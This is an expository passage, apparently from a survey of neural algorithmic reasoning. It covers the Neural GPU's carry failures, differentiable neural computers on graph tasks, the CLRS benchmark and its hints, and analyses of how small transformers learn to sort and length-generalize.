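To test the role of luck, Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. Very few networks fell in between, which suggests that a few had learned a substantially better rule for carrying. By rough extrapolation, Price and colleagues estimate that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that carries for 1,000 digits.

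A network that multiplied random 100-digit decimal numbers with less than 1% error also multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded with zeros like this. The chance that two random 100-digit numbers both begin with 99 zeros is one in 10¹⁹⁸, so random tests would never have found these errors. Networks with different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging the outputs of several networks would remove the errors. Averaging would not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them.

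Later work made training much more reliable. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) describes an improved version that learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000. All the trained networks had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. But a network can have an error rate below 1% and still fail systematically, as the carry calculation shows.

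Papazov and colleagues, whose networks learn from traces, tested them on all pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit, including for decimal multiplication, and found no errors at the largest sizes they tested. For addition, this test is easier than it looks, because no carry has to travel past the next column. In 777 + 555, every column produces a carry from its own digits, and in 444 + 555 there are no carries. Their proofs about the machines extracted from the networks are better evidence that longer carries are handled correctly.

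### A network with a memory

The grid of a Neural GPU holds the input and all the intermediate results together. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, separated computing from storage. Their differentiable neural computer, or DNC, consists of an LSTM, called the controller, and a memory with N rows, each holding a list of numbers. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, compare the controller to a computer's processor and the memory to its RAM.

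An ordinary computer reads one address at a time. Training by small adjustments needs something smoother, since there is nothing halfway between reading row 5 and reading row 6. The DNC therefore reads a weighted average of all the rows. If w[i] is the weight on row i, the result is the sum of w[i] × M[i] over all the rows M[i]. To write, it changes entry j of row i to

M[i, j] × (1 − w[i] × e[j]) + w[i] × v[j],

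where the controller's output e specifies what to erase and v what to add. If the whole weight is on one row and every entry of e is 1, v replaces that row and the others stay as they were. The DNC has three ways to set the weights:

- For content lookup, the controller outputs a key, and the DNC gives most weight to the rows that resemble it. The weight on row i is proportional to exp(β × D), where D measures the similarity between the key and the row, and a larger β concentrates the weight on the best match. A key that matches only part of a row still retrieves the whole row.
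- A table L records the order of writing. L[i, j] is close to 1 if the DNC wrote to row i directly after row j. After writing to rows 5, 2 and 9 in that order, L[2, 5] and L[9, 2] are close to 1. Multiplying the current weights by L then moves a read from row 5 to row 2, and multiplying again moves it to row 9. The transposed table moves it backwards.
- For allocation, the DNC keeps a usage value between 0 and 1 for every row. Writing raises the value, the controller can lower it after a read, and new information can go to the least used row.

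Reading uses content lookup and the write-order links, and writing uses content lookup and allocation.

### The Underground and the family tree

Graves and colleagues trained DNCs to answer questions about graphs. The input is a list of connections in random order, such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central), followed by a question. In training, the graphs were random and the names were random numbers from 0 to 999. The network could not memorize a map and had to store each new one in memory. Without further training, they then tested it on the interchange stations in the centre of the London Underground, with 84 connections, and on an invented family tree with 54. The scores are averages over 20 trained networks:

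| Task | What the network has to do | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Follow a list of lines from a starting station and report every stop | Random seven-step routes on the Underground | 98.8% |
| Shortest path | Get from one station to another in as few steps as possible | All four-step shortest paths on the Underground | 55.3% |
| Inference | Find a relative, such as Freya's maternal great uncle | Four-step relations in the family tree | 81.8% |

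In the inference task, each of 400 labels stood for a sequence of two to five basic relations. Graves and colleagues never gave the network these sequences, so it had to learn what each label meant from the answers in training.

The traversal network wrote each connection to its own row of memory, then wrote the question below. While the network answered, one read head (a unit that reads from memory) followed the write-order links to retrieve the instructions in order. The other looked up rows by their content. Near the end of one route, its key contained a station and a line but no destination, and the best-matching row contained the complete connection, including the destination, Tottenham Court Road. Looking up each destination this way is the general procedure for following a route. On shortest-path questions, the network appeared to explore outwards from both ends until the two searches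 met.

A curriculum was essential for all the graph tasks. For traversal, successive lessons increased the number of points in the graph, the connections per point and the steps in the route. For traversal and inference, the network moved to the next lesson when it solved 90% of problems, and a tenth of the examples came from earlier lessons so that it would not forget them. The threshold for shortest paths was 80%. The best LSTM that Graves and colleagues found in an extensive search never completed the first traversal lesson. It averaged 37% accuracy after almost two million examples, whereas DNCs finished the whole curriculum after about one million.

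The network got the most help on shortest path, the task where it scored lowest. The program allowed only connections that led out of the current station. In training, when the network made a wrong move, an optimal planner could recompute the shortest path from its new position and supply the next correct step. Such supervision requires a program that already solves the problem. Christiano and colleagues later used distances in a graph as one of their tasks without giving the model the answers.

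The DNC also had only ten steps to work out a path after receiving the question, however large the graph was. In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) found that this fixed number limits what the network learns. They trained DNCs on graphs with at most 75 connections and tested them on larger ones, including graphs with 200. Networks trained with ten steps generalized poorly, and giving them more steps at test time did not help, because they worked only with about 5 to 15. Networks whose number of steps equalled the size of the input did much better. Once they had enough steps, their accuracy mostly stayed high with more, as if they had finished and were holding the answer. A large fixed number of steps worked nearly as well but took four times as long to train.

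Graves and colleagues had shown that a traversal network trained with 256 rows of memory could use additional rows without retraining, but Shamshoum and colleagues found that for shortest paths, increasing the memory from 200 rows to 1,000 reduced accuracy to almost zero at every graph size. Content lookup spread its weight too thinly over the extra rows, much as attention does on long inputs. Increasing β by about half largely restored accuracy. Even so, whether a network generalized could still depend on the random seed.

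### What the special designs gained

The Neural GPU added computation that grows with the input, and the DNC added storage outside the hidden state. The algorithms need these resources, and an LSTM lacks them. The benefits were large, since the LSTMs in these comparisons could not learn multiplication or traversal even at the sizes used in training. But having enough steps to carry a digit 2,000 places did not guarantee that a network would learn to do so.

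Some comparisons exaggerate how much the Neural GPU's design contributes to its results. *Universal Transformers* (2018) trained several networks on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 400. It reports 100% exact match on addition for the Neural GPU and 2% for the paper's own model, a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. However, only the Neural GPU was trained with a special curriculum.

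The arrangement of the input can matter as much as the network. Price and colleagues found that writing the two numbers one above the other made addition easier for small Neural GPUs but multiplication harder. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arranges the products of all pairs of bits in a two-dimensional grid, so that every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. With this layout, a cellular automaton with 321 learned weights multiplied without error numbers up to 683 times longer than those in training. Five other designs, including transformers, failed with the same layout, so the automaton's design mattered too, but it worked because Wei had arranged the problem to suit it.

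Special memories also keep an advantage on some tasks. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), a recurrent network with a tape was the only network in an earlier comparison to extrapolate on binary addition, while the best improved transformers and recurrent variants reach 64.5%. The tape network got its best scores when its designers gave its reading head the ability to jump by exactly the length of the input.

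The advantage disappeared outside algorithmic tasks. Kaiser and Bengio (2016), in *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, had to extend the Neural GPU's type of memory before it matched attention on machine translation. Collier and Beel (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Neural Networks for Machine Translation*, found that a DNC translated no better than a recurrent network with attention, and that the two models had learned to translate in almost the same way.

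Transformers replaced both designs. Their attention resembles the DNC's content lookup, but they have a fixed number of layers and no separate memory to write to. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), transformers with specially formatted inputs generalize on arithmetic to two to three times the training length. A language model that writes out its reasoning regains some of what the older designs had, because it can reread what it has written and take more steps on a harder problem. The model in the 2018 amplification experiments, also a transformer, could not do this. It received a graph as a set of facts, looked them up by attention, and could copy symbols from the input into its answer.

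## The CLRS benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms

Researchers tested the Neural GPU mainly on arithmetic and the DNC on questions about graphs, so their results don't show which network learns algorithms better. Research on *graph neural networks* later had the same problem. These networks keep a list of numbers for every node (point) of a graph and update it with information from other nodes. Each paper had its own generated data and its own tests. Even two papers on shortest paths used different measures of success, because one network represented path lengths in binary and the other did not.

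Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind released a common set of tasks in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) so that researchers could compare their networks directly. They took the tasks from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the book.

### Thirty algorithms in one format

The textbook offered 94 algorithms and data structures. Veličković and colleagues left out problems with no known fast exact solution, since they needed correct answers for large instances. They also left out tasks with numerical answers, because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. Shortest paths stayed in because a network can predict which connections belong to a path without giving its length. Merge sort dropped out because it needs memory beyond the items in its input. Thirty algorithms remained:

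| Family | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Sorting | Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort |
| Searching | Minimum, binary search, quickselect |
| Divide and conquer | Maximum subarray |
| Greedy | Activity selection, task scheduling |
| Dynamic programming | Matrix chain order, longest common subsequence, optimal binary search tree |
| Graphs | Breadth-first and depth-first search, topological sort, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, two algorithms for minimum spanning trees, four for shortest paths |
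| Strings | Naive string matching, Knuth–Morris–Pratt |
| Geometry | Segment intersection, Graham scan, Jarvis' march |

The benchmark presents every instance as a graph. In sorting, each list item is a node, and in string matching, each character is. Every node has a number between 0 and 1 that gives its position in the original order. The correct answer usually consists of marks on nodes or of pointers from one node to another.

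Each instance comes with *hints*, which record the algorithm's variables after every step. They are execution traces like those of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, but in a format that all thirty algorithms share. Only the hints distinguish the four sorting algorithms, since all four produce the same output for a given list.

For each algorithm, the standard training set has 1,000 instances of 16 nodes, and the test set usually has 32 instances of 64 nodes. The benchmark therefore measures length generalization by default.

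### Insertion sort, step by step

Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and inserts each item into the correct place among the items before it. Veličković and colleagues use the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 as their example. The network does not move any numbers. Every node has a pointer to the node before it in the list, the first node points to itself, and sorting means changing the pointers. In the table, 4→2 means that node 4 points to node 2:

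| Item inserted | Goes in front of | List afterwards | New pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5→5, 2→5, 4→2, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2→2, 5→2, 4→5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4→2, 5→4, 3→5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3→2, 4→3, 1→5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1→1, 2→1 |

The input is the five values and their positions. The hint at each step gives all five current pointers, the item being inserted and the node it goes in front of. The output is the final set of pointers.

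An encoder first turns the input and the current hint into a list of numbers h[i] for every node i. The network then carries out one round of *message passing*. Leaving out the information that belongs to the graph as a whole, the update is

new h[i] = g(h[i], max over j of f(h[i], h[j], e[i, j])).

Here f computes a message from node j to node i, and e[i, j] describes the connection between them. The maximum combines the incoming messages entry by entry, and g uses the result to update the node. A decoder then predicts the next hint from the updated nodes. Training adjusts f and g, which are the same for all nodes.

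One round of message passing is enough to insert an item. When the algorithm inserts 3 into 2, 4, 5, the new predecessor of node 3 is the largest sorted value below 3. If f returns the value of each sorted node below 3 and a very low number for every other node, the maximum is 2. The textbook program moves 3 back one place at a time, past 5 and then past 4. Veličković and colleagues left those moves out of the hints because a graph network can compare 3 with every node at once. They tried to arrange all the hints so that one round leads from each hint to the next.

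The match is even closer for the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths by repeating the update

d[i] = min over j of (d[j] + w[j, i]),

where d[i] is the shortest distance found so far from the start to node i, and w[j, i] is the length of the connection from j to i. The sum corresponds to the message and the minimum to the way messages combine. Researchers call such a match *algorithmic alignment*, and earlier theoretical work had shown that better-aligned networks can learn from fewer examples.

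In training, the network receives the correct hint at each step with probability 0.5 and its own prediction otherwise. During testing it uses only its own predictions, so a mistake in one step can affect all later ones. It still gets some help from the algorithm, because the number of hints in the correct trace determines how many rounds the network performs.

### What happened at 64 nodes

The benchmark's score, micro-F1, is the share of correct pointers when the answer consists of pointers. It is more lenient than exact match.

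Veličković and colleagues tested five networks, and the table gives the scores of three at 64 nodes. In the message-passing network, every node exchanges messages with every other node. The pointer graph network sends messages only along connections that the input or the hints mark. The memory network treats the connections as entries to look up.

| Family | Message-passing network | Pointer graph network | Memory network |
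|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 11.8% | 15.5% | 71.5% |
| Searching | 41.2% | 56.1% | 34.4% |
| Divide and conquer | 20.3% | 65.2% | 13.1% |
| Greedy | 82.4% | 75.8% | 53.4% |
| Dynamic programming | 65.1% | 70.6% | 67.9% |
| Graphs | 62.8% | 60.3% | 24.1% |
| Strings | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Geometry | 73.1% | 61.2% | 45.1% |

The pointer graph network had the best average over the thirty algorithms, at 52.3%. The message-passing network averaged 51.0%, although it had scored above 90% on nearly every task at 16 nodes. Between 16 and 64 nodes, its score fell from 100% to 3.9% on naive string matching (picking a node at random would score about 1.6%), from 100% to 6.5% on depth-first search, and from 95.7% to 11.3% on quicksort. Its score stayed at 99.9% on breadth-first search, which spreads out from the starting node in all directions at once.

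Testing at much larger sizes takes much more computation because the standard networks connect every node with every other, and 64 nodes have 16 times as many pairs as 16 nodes. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) extends the benchmark with algorithms that need messages only between neighbouring nodes, which makes larger graphs practical.

### When hints do not help

Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress. They argued that many procedures can fit a small set of inputs and outputs, and that hints show the network which one to learn.

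The sorting results suggest that the network's score depends a lot on which procedure the hints describe. The pointer graph network scored 44% with hints from insertion sort but only 5% to 6% with hints from bubble sort, heapsort or quicksort, although all four algorithms sort lists. The algorithms also take different numbers of steps, so the content of the hints may not explain the whole difference.

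Training with hints can even give worse results than training without them. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, trained their network with and without hints. Hints improved the results on six tasks, including depth-first search and longest common subsequence, but not on most of the others. When trained on 16 nodes and tested on 160, the networks without hints kept high accuracy on breadth-first search, shortest paths and minimum spanning trees, while the networks with hints did less well.

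This comparison favoured the networks without hints. Predicting hints takes up memory, so Yu and colleagues gave the networks with hints 8 layers and the others 32 to 80. They warn that their results do not show that hints are intrinsically a disadvantage. There are still reasons to expect hints to hurt performance. A network that compares all nodes at once may have a quicker way to sort than bubble sort, but hints train it to follow the slower procedure. Feeding predicted hints back into the network also gives early mistakes more chances to spread.

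Other researchers have kept using hints but modified them or the network. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) describes two examples. Hint-ReLIC added hints with the pointers reversed and got every node right on larger depth-first search problems. Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning (DNAR) solved several of the benchmark's problems with 100% correctness. It restricts each node to a set of discrete states and handles the numbers separately, so its operations closely resemble those of the original algorithms. According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, this design does not carry over well to optimization problems that need approximate solutions.

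### A stack for depth-first search

Depth-first search follows connections to new nodes for as long as it can. At a dead end it goes back to the previous node and tries that node's other connections. If the search has gone from node 4 to 5 to 6 and finds nothing new at 6, it returns to 5, and then to 4 if 5 has nothing new either.

The textbook program does this by recursion. Each visit to a node is a function call that cannot finish until the search has explored everything reachable from that node. The computer pushes each call onto a stack when it begins and pops it off when it ends. In a long chain of nodes, there can be as many unfinished calls as nodes, too many for a memory of fixed size.

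The benchmark's original hints make a stack unnecessary because they record the predecessor of every node. The network can see that 6 came from 5 and 5 from 4. Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković argue in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) that these hints therefore teach something other than the recursive algorithm. Their hints give only the current node's predecessor, along with each node's status (unvisited, in progress or finished). At node 6, the network can see that it should return to 5, but to go back further it must have saved 5's predecessor.

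Jürß and colleagues gave the network a stack. At every step the network predicts whether to push, pop or do nothing, and it learns this from the program's actual pushes and pops. They tried a single stack for the whole graph and a separate stack for every node. They also recorded each node's predecessor during the search, so the network did not have to output all the predecessors at the end. In some runs they removed the hidden state that passes from step to step, because the network could use it in place of the stack.

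They trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes and tested on graphs of 32 and 96. Every row after the first uses the new hints and the new way of recording answers:

| Network | 32 nodes | 96 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original hints, no stack | 99.8% | 53.9% |
| Hidden state, no stack | 100% | 78.7% |
| Hidden state, one stack for the graph | 100% | 82.2% |
| No hidden state, no stack | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| No hidden state, one stack for the graph | 98.0% | 73.0% |
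| No hidden state, one stack per node | 100% | 100% |

The stack accounted for less than half of the total improvement at 96 nodes. The new hints and the new way of recording answers had already raised accuracy from 54% to 79%. A single stack for the whole graph should be enough in theory, but it added at most a few points at this size. Jürß and colleagues think storing information for every node is easier for the network than learning which node matters.

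The network with a stack per node answered every test correctly in three training runs. An existing program had to supply the correct pushes and pops, as with the traces for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. Jürß and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could teach a network to use a stack where no such program exists.

### Sharing between tasks

Each baseline network learned a single algorithm. In 2022 Ibarz and colleagues trained one network on all thirty. The tasks share the message-passing part of the network, but each has its own encoder and decoder. Their design, Triplet-GMPNN, also raised the average score for networks each trained on a single task to 76.0%.

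Training one network on all the tasks at once had mixed effects. *Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a shared network with networks trained separately on each of 15 tasks. The shared network did better on six, including Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching, where accuracy rose from 19.5% to 51.6%. It did worse on the other nine, including bubble sort, where accuracy fell from 67.7% to 52.9%. Li and colleagues chose tasks on which sharing helped or did little harm, so the results for all thirty may be worse.

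Their own method lets a network use solved examples while it works. For each problem, it draws 240 examples from the training data. A second encoder picks two successive steps from each example and condenses them into a list of numbers. The network then draws on these lists through attention. The score on Knuth–Morris–Pratt rose to 71.2%, and the score on heapsort rose from 31.0% to 85.7%, but the score on depth-first search fell from 47.8% to 40.8%.

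When the examples came from all thirty tasks, the networks usually attended most to a task from a different family. The quicksort network, for instance, attended most to breadth-first search. Li and colleagues then trained each of the 15 tasks with only the task it had attended to most. All 15 did better than when trained alone, although some by only a fraction of a point. It is unclear what the networks get from the examples, since a sorting algorithm does not use the solution to another problem.

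### The same algorithms as text

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the instances and their hints into text for language models. To sort the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the model has to write 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then each later state, then the sorted list. The text includes hints only for the variable that becomes the answer, because complete hints would be too long for small models.

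The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on all thirty algorithms. They used 10,000 examples of each training size, with no size above 31. The model had no tools for running code. Changing how it encoded positions helped on larger instances, but accuracy still fell quickly beyond the training sizes.

The paper contrasts this with graph networks, which it describes as generalizing easily to inputs four times as large. The researchers suspect that language models do worse because they must write an answer one token at a time, whereas a graph network can predict all parts of the answer at once. Part of the contrast may come from the scoring. CLRS-Text requires an exact match, so one wrong number in a list of 64 fails the whole answer, while the graph benchmark would still give credit for the other 63.

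Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model that saw two worked examples of each task, did worse than the trained Gemma. These results are from 2024, before models that reason at length in writing became common. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 succeeded on other algorithmic tasks up to size 128, which suggests that current models would do considerably better. *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) turned the CLRS tasks into word problems and asked ChatGPT to carry out a named algorithm. If a model can run code, such a test mostly measures whether it can write a textbook program, and many copies of these programs are online.

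### Higher scores and what they measure

The best average score on the graph benchmark has risen a long way since 2022:

| System | Average over 30 tasks at 64 nodes |
|---|---|
| Pointer graph network (2022) | 52.3% |
| Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | 76.0% |
| Open-book (2025) | 82.9% |
| Spark (2026) | 83.9% |
| GraphIR (2026) | 89.2% |
| FloydNet (2026) | 96.6% |

*Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) introduces Spark, in which a language model proposes changes to a network's design over many rounds. *GraphIR* (2026) describes a similar search and provides the scores for both. Both searches used only the depth-first search task, on which GraphIR's design scored 94.7%, but the resulting designs also did well on most other tasks. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) instead changes the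 encoder, gives it its own training objective, and reports consistent improvements.

FloydNet keeps a list of numbers for every pair of nodes. It updates the pair (i, k) by combining the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible j, much as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the distance from i to k by trying routes through each j. The amount of computation is proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, so an instance of 64 nodes takes about 64 times as much as one of 16.

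The systems were not all trained and scored in the same way. The open-book average takes the best of three network designs on each task. FloydNet's average appears to come from training on an unlimited supply of new instances instead of the fixed set, a change that raised its accuracy on Knuth–Morris–Pratt from 27% to 99%. Yu and colleagues also list Triplet-GMPNN at 80.0%, four points higher than the other papers do, so small differences between papers mean little.

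*Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation* treats success on CLRS as evidence that a network solves problems in a way that matches the algorithm's steps. FloydNet's results are a reason to doubt this. FloydNet reached 100% on the sorting tasks, where hints had not helped it. Without hints, a network trained on "quicksort" and one trained on "bubble sort" have the same task of putting a list in order. A perfect score therefore shows that a network can sort lists of 64 items, but not which algorithm it uses.

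Yu and colleagues examined FloydNet's layers while it searched for the maximum subarray, the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Successive layers held intermediate results like those of the textbook algorithm, which keeps track of the best stretch so far. Yu and colleagues say this is consistent with the network updating a running result, but does not prove that it follows the algorithm faithfully. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) points out that comparatively few studies have checked whether a network's intermediate steps follow the reference algorithm. Its network for insertion sort separates swapping numbers from moving between discrete states, which gives researchers definite steps to compare with the algorithm's.

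## Two ways a transformer learns to sort

Two networks with the same design and training data can both score perfectly while using different procedures. Gatmiry and colleagues found this in transformers small enough to analyze in detail. They trained many copies on the same lists of 16 integers in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All the networks they compared sorted lists of 16 perfectly, but only some could sort longer ones.

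### Switching off a layer

Each network has two layers. Each layer has an attention step, followed by a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that processes every position separately. Attention usually runs in several parallel units called heads, but these networks have one head per layer, which makes them easier to analyse. They have no positional encoding.

Sorting requires only one layer of attention. After writing a number z, the network has to find the smallest input number above z, and a single attention step can do that. The second layer is therefore optional, and a trained network may or may not use it. To find out, Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second layer's attention, kept its MLP, and tested the network again on lists of 16.

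Some networks still sorted every list, while the others sorted almost none. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first kind of solution *single-stage* and the second *two-stage*. Switching off the first layer's attention reduced accuracy to zero in every network.

They then tested the intact networks on lists of every length from 2 up to the vocabulary size, at which a list contains every possible number. Unlike the single-stage networks, the two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

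In a single-stage network, attention usually puts the most weight on the correct next number and some on larger numbers nearby. If the network has just written 41 and the next numbers are 44, 47 and 52, attention produces a blend of the three. Sometimes the largest weight is on the wrong number and the network still answers correctly. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that attention selects a set of candidates and that the MLPs and the output layer choose among them.

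### What changes in longer lists

A blend is harder to read when the candidates are close together, and numbers get closer together as lists grow. K numbers split the range from 0 to N + 1 into K + 1 gaps, so the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1).

With numbers from 1 to 8, the average gap is 3 in a list of two and 1.8 in a list of four. A list of eight has to contain every number, so each gap is exactly 1. On average, a fraction K/N of the neighbouring pairs in a sorted list are consecutive integers. For numbers up to 8, that is a quarter in lists of two and half in lists of four. The fraction follows from the N − 1 pairs of consecutive integers between 1 and N. A random list contains both members of any given pair with probability K(K − 1)/(N(N − 1)), so it contains K(K − 1)/N consecutive pairs on average, out of K − 1 pairs of neighbours.

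The same calculation for a vocabulary of 256, which many of the experiments used, gives:

| Length of list | Average gap | Neighbours that are consecutive | Stretches of eight consecutive integers per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.000000008 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.003 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 0.9 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 249 |

A list of 16 contains about one consecutive pair on average, so these pairs are common in training. Long crowded stretches are rare. We should expect only about two stretches of eight consecutive integers among the roughly 250 million training lists, whereas lists of 128 contain nearly one such stretch each.

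Single-stage networks fail to sort crowded lists even when the lists are short, so length itself is not the problem. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave the networks shuffled runs of consecutive integers, only the two-stage networks could sort them.

Training on longer lists helped single-stage networks sort crowded numbers, but it made networks worse at jumping across wide gaps, which are rare in longer lists. Among networks trained on lists of 32, the single-stage ones got 89% of the numbers right on a list of 32 consecutive integers, and the two-stage ones got all of them right. When training used lists of 64, where crowding is more common, the single-stage networks also scored 100%. Every network handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it, and that size shrank as the training lists grew.

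The two-stage networks, which use both layers, all sorted the longest lists essentially perfectly when trained on lists of 16 or more items. With shorter training lists, results varied from one network to the next, and none was perfect.

### How the first layer can narrow the search

Gatmiry and colleagues propose two mechanisms that may explain why two-stage networks succeed. In one, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second layer handles larger ones.

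Several measurements support this. With the second layer's attention switched off, most two-stage networks still predicted the next number perfectly when it was exactly one higher than the current number. As the gap between the two numbers widened, the first layer attended less to the unsorted input and more to the separator and the numbers already written, none of which can be the next number.

The researchers also forced each layer in turn to attend to a wrong number and counted how often the network then wrote that number. When the true gap was 1, how often it did so varied widely between networks. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer's direct contribution almost never changed the answer, while redirecting the second layer almost always did. This is causal evidence that the second layer increasingly determines the answer as gaps widen. This division of labour may be what lets these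 networks sort consecutive integers, but that remains a hypothesis.

For the other mechanism, Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that the first layer gives the second an upper bound on the next number, which would matter most at intermediate gaps. Suppose the network has just written 250 and the next numbers are 262, 281 and 305. If the first layer attends to 281, the second only has to choose between 262 and 281. At average gap sizes, the second layer attends most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

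They tested this by measuring the second layer's attention score,

s(z, x, t, y).

Here z is the number just written, and t is an input number the second layer might attend to. The numbers x and y are what the first layer attended to at the positions of z and t, respectively. The scores depended strongly on x but hardly at all on y, and they were high when t was between z and x. With z fixed at 250, the number the second layer favoured usually lay between 250 and x. It rose with x, then levelled off at about 300.

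Another hypothesis is that a narrow window makes the task easier, because the second layer would need to correctly rank only the numbers inside it, not the whole vocabulary. But the hint can't explain how the networks sort consecutive integers, because the pattern broke down when x was very close to z.

Two-stage networks spread their attention over fewer numbers. On lists eight times the training length, an average of 3.1 numbers each received more than 4% of the first layer's attention, compared with 8.7 in single-stage networks.

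### What decides which solution a network learns

The starting weights are random, but researchers can choose their typical size. In one experiment with 100 networks, both layers started with weights whose standard deviation was 0.01, and 26% of the networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights starts learning sooner. If the first layer solves the task by itself, training doesn't push the second to become useful.

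Task difficulty also matters. Nearly all networks with a vocabulary of 64 were single-stage, while most with a vocabulary of 512 were two-stage.

The failure of single-stage networks depends on having one attention head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, networks sorted long lists even if they had only one layer or did not use the second. Networks with four layers and one head per layer followed the original pattern. Those that relied only on the first layer failed on long lists, and all the others succeeded.

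### Minimum-finding and coins

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to output the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Again, some networks used the second layer and others did not. Unlike in sorting, the single-stage networks did better on longer lists, so solutions that use more of the network don't always generalize better.

The two kinds of network fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks do poorly when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which is rare in lists of 16 numbers but common in long lists. Single-stage networks handle these lists better but do worse with repeated numbers.

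A possible reason for the trouble with repeats is that attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score. If the minimum has score a₁ and there are n copies of the next number, each with score a₂, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

a₁ − a₂ > log n.

The required difference is 2.7 for 15 copies and 6.9 for 1,000. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that a second layer helps make such fine distinctions.

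The third task is making change with a greedy rule, which always subtracts the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 15, the network has to write the remainders 3, 2, 1 and 0, even though three coins of 5 would use fewer coins. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better to larger sets of coins. However, the networks did not split into two clear groups, and the relationship was weaker than for sorting.

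Across the three tasks, generalization depends on whether the inputs a solution gets wrong become more common as lists grow. The amount of the network in use does not predict generalization.

### Which tasks transformers can extend

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict length generalization from the task alone. They proposed what became known as the RASP-L conjecture. RASP is a programming language designed to match what a transformer can compute. Each line either changes every position separately or performs one attention step, and there are no loops. RASP-L leaves out operations that transformers can represent but have difficulty learning, such as most arithmetic on positions. A RASP-L program can check whether one position comes before another, but it can't calculate the middle of the input.

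According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to length-generalize if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on other inputs.

Sorting takes one line in RASP-L, because an attention step can return the smallest of the values it selects. Transformers did well on lists of 50 numbers when the maximum training length was at least 35. Copying a string also takes a short program if no symbol repeats, since the next symbol is whatever followed the current one in the input. With only two symbols, that lookup finds many matches, and transformers failed to copy longer strings. They also failed on parity and ordinary addition.

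Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to improve results on addition. They labelled the digits of the two numbers and had the network write the answer from right to left, which gives addition a shorter program. They tested this on sums with the longest possible carries, the kind the Neural GPU had failed on. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly. Networks that wrote the answer from left to right failed this test until training included enough long carries.

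Intermediate steps helped transformers compute parity but made it harder for them to find the most common symbol in a string. For the second task, the steps Zhou and colleagues chose took a longer program to produce than the answer alone.

The sorting study complicates the conjecture, because some networks failed on longer lists even though sorting has a one-line program. The training data may explain this. Zhou and colleagues trained on lengths from 1 up to a maximum, and when they trained a network to count using sequences of a single length, it did not generalize at all. Gatmiry and colleagues trained each network on a single length, 16 in most experiments, and a network can sort lists of 16 with a method that fails on crowded lists. Still, the two-stage networks show that training on one length can be enough for sorting.

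The two studies also disagree about positional encodings. Gatmiry and colleagues say that leaving them out is necessary for length generalization. But Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with learned positional encodings, and these still sorted lists longer than those in training, because shifting the examples during training exposed the models to every position.

### Testing a stricter version

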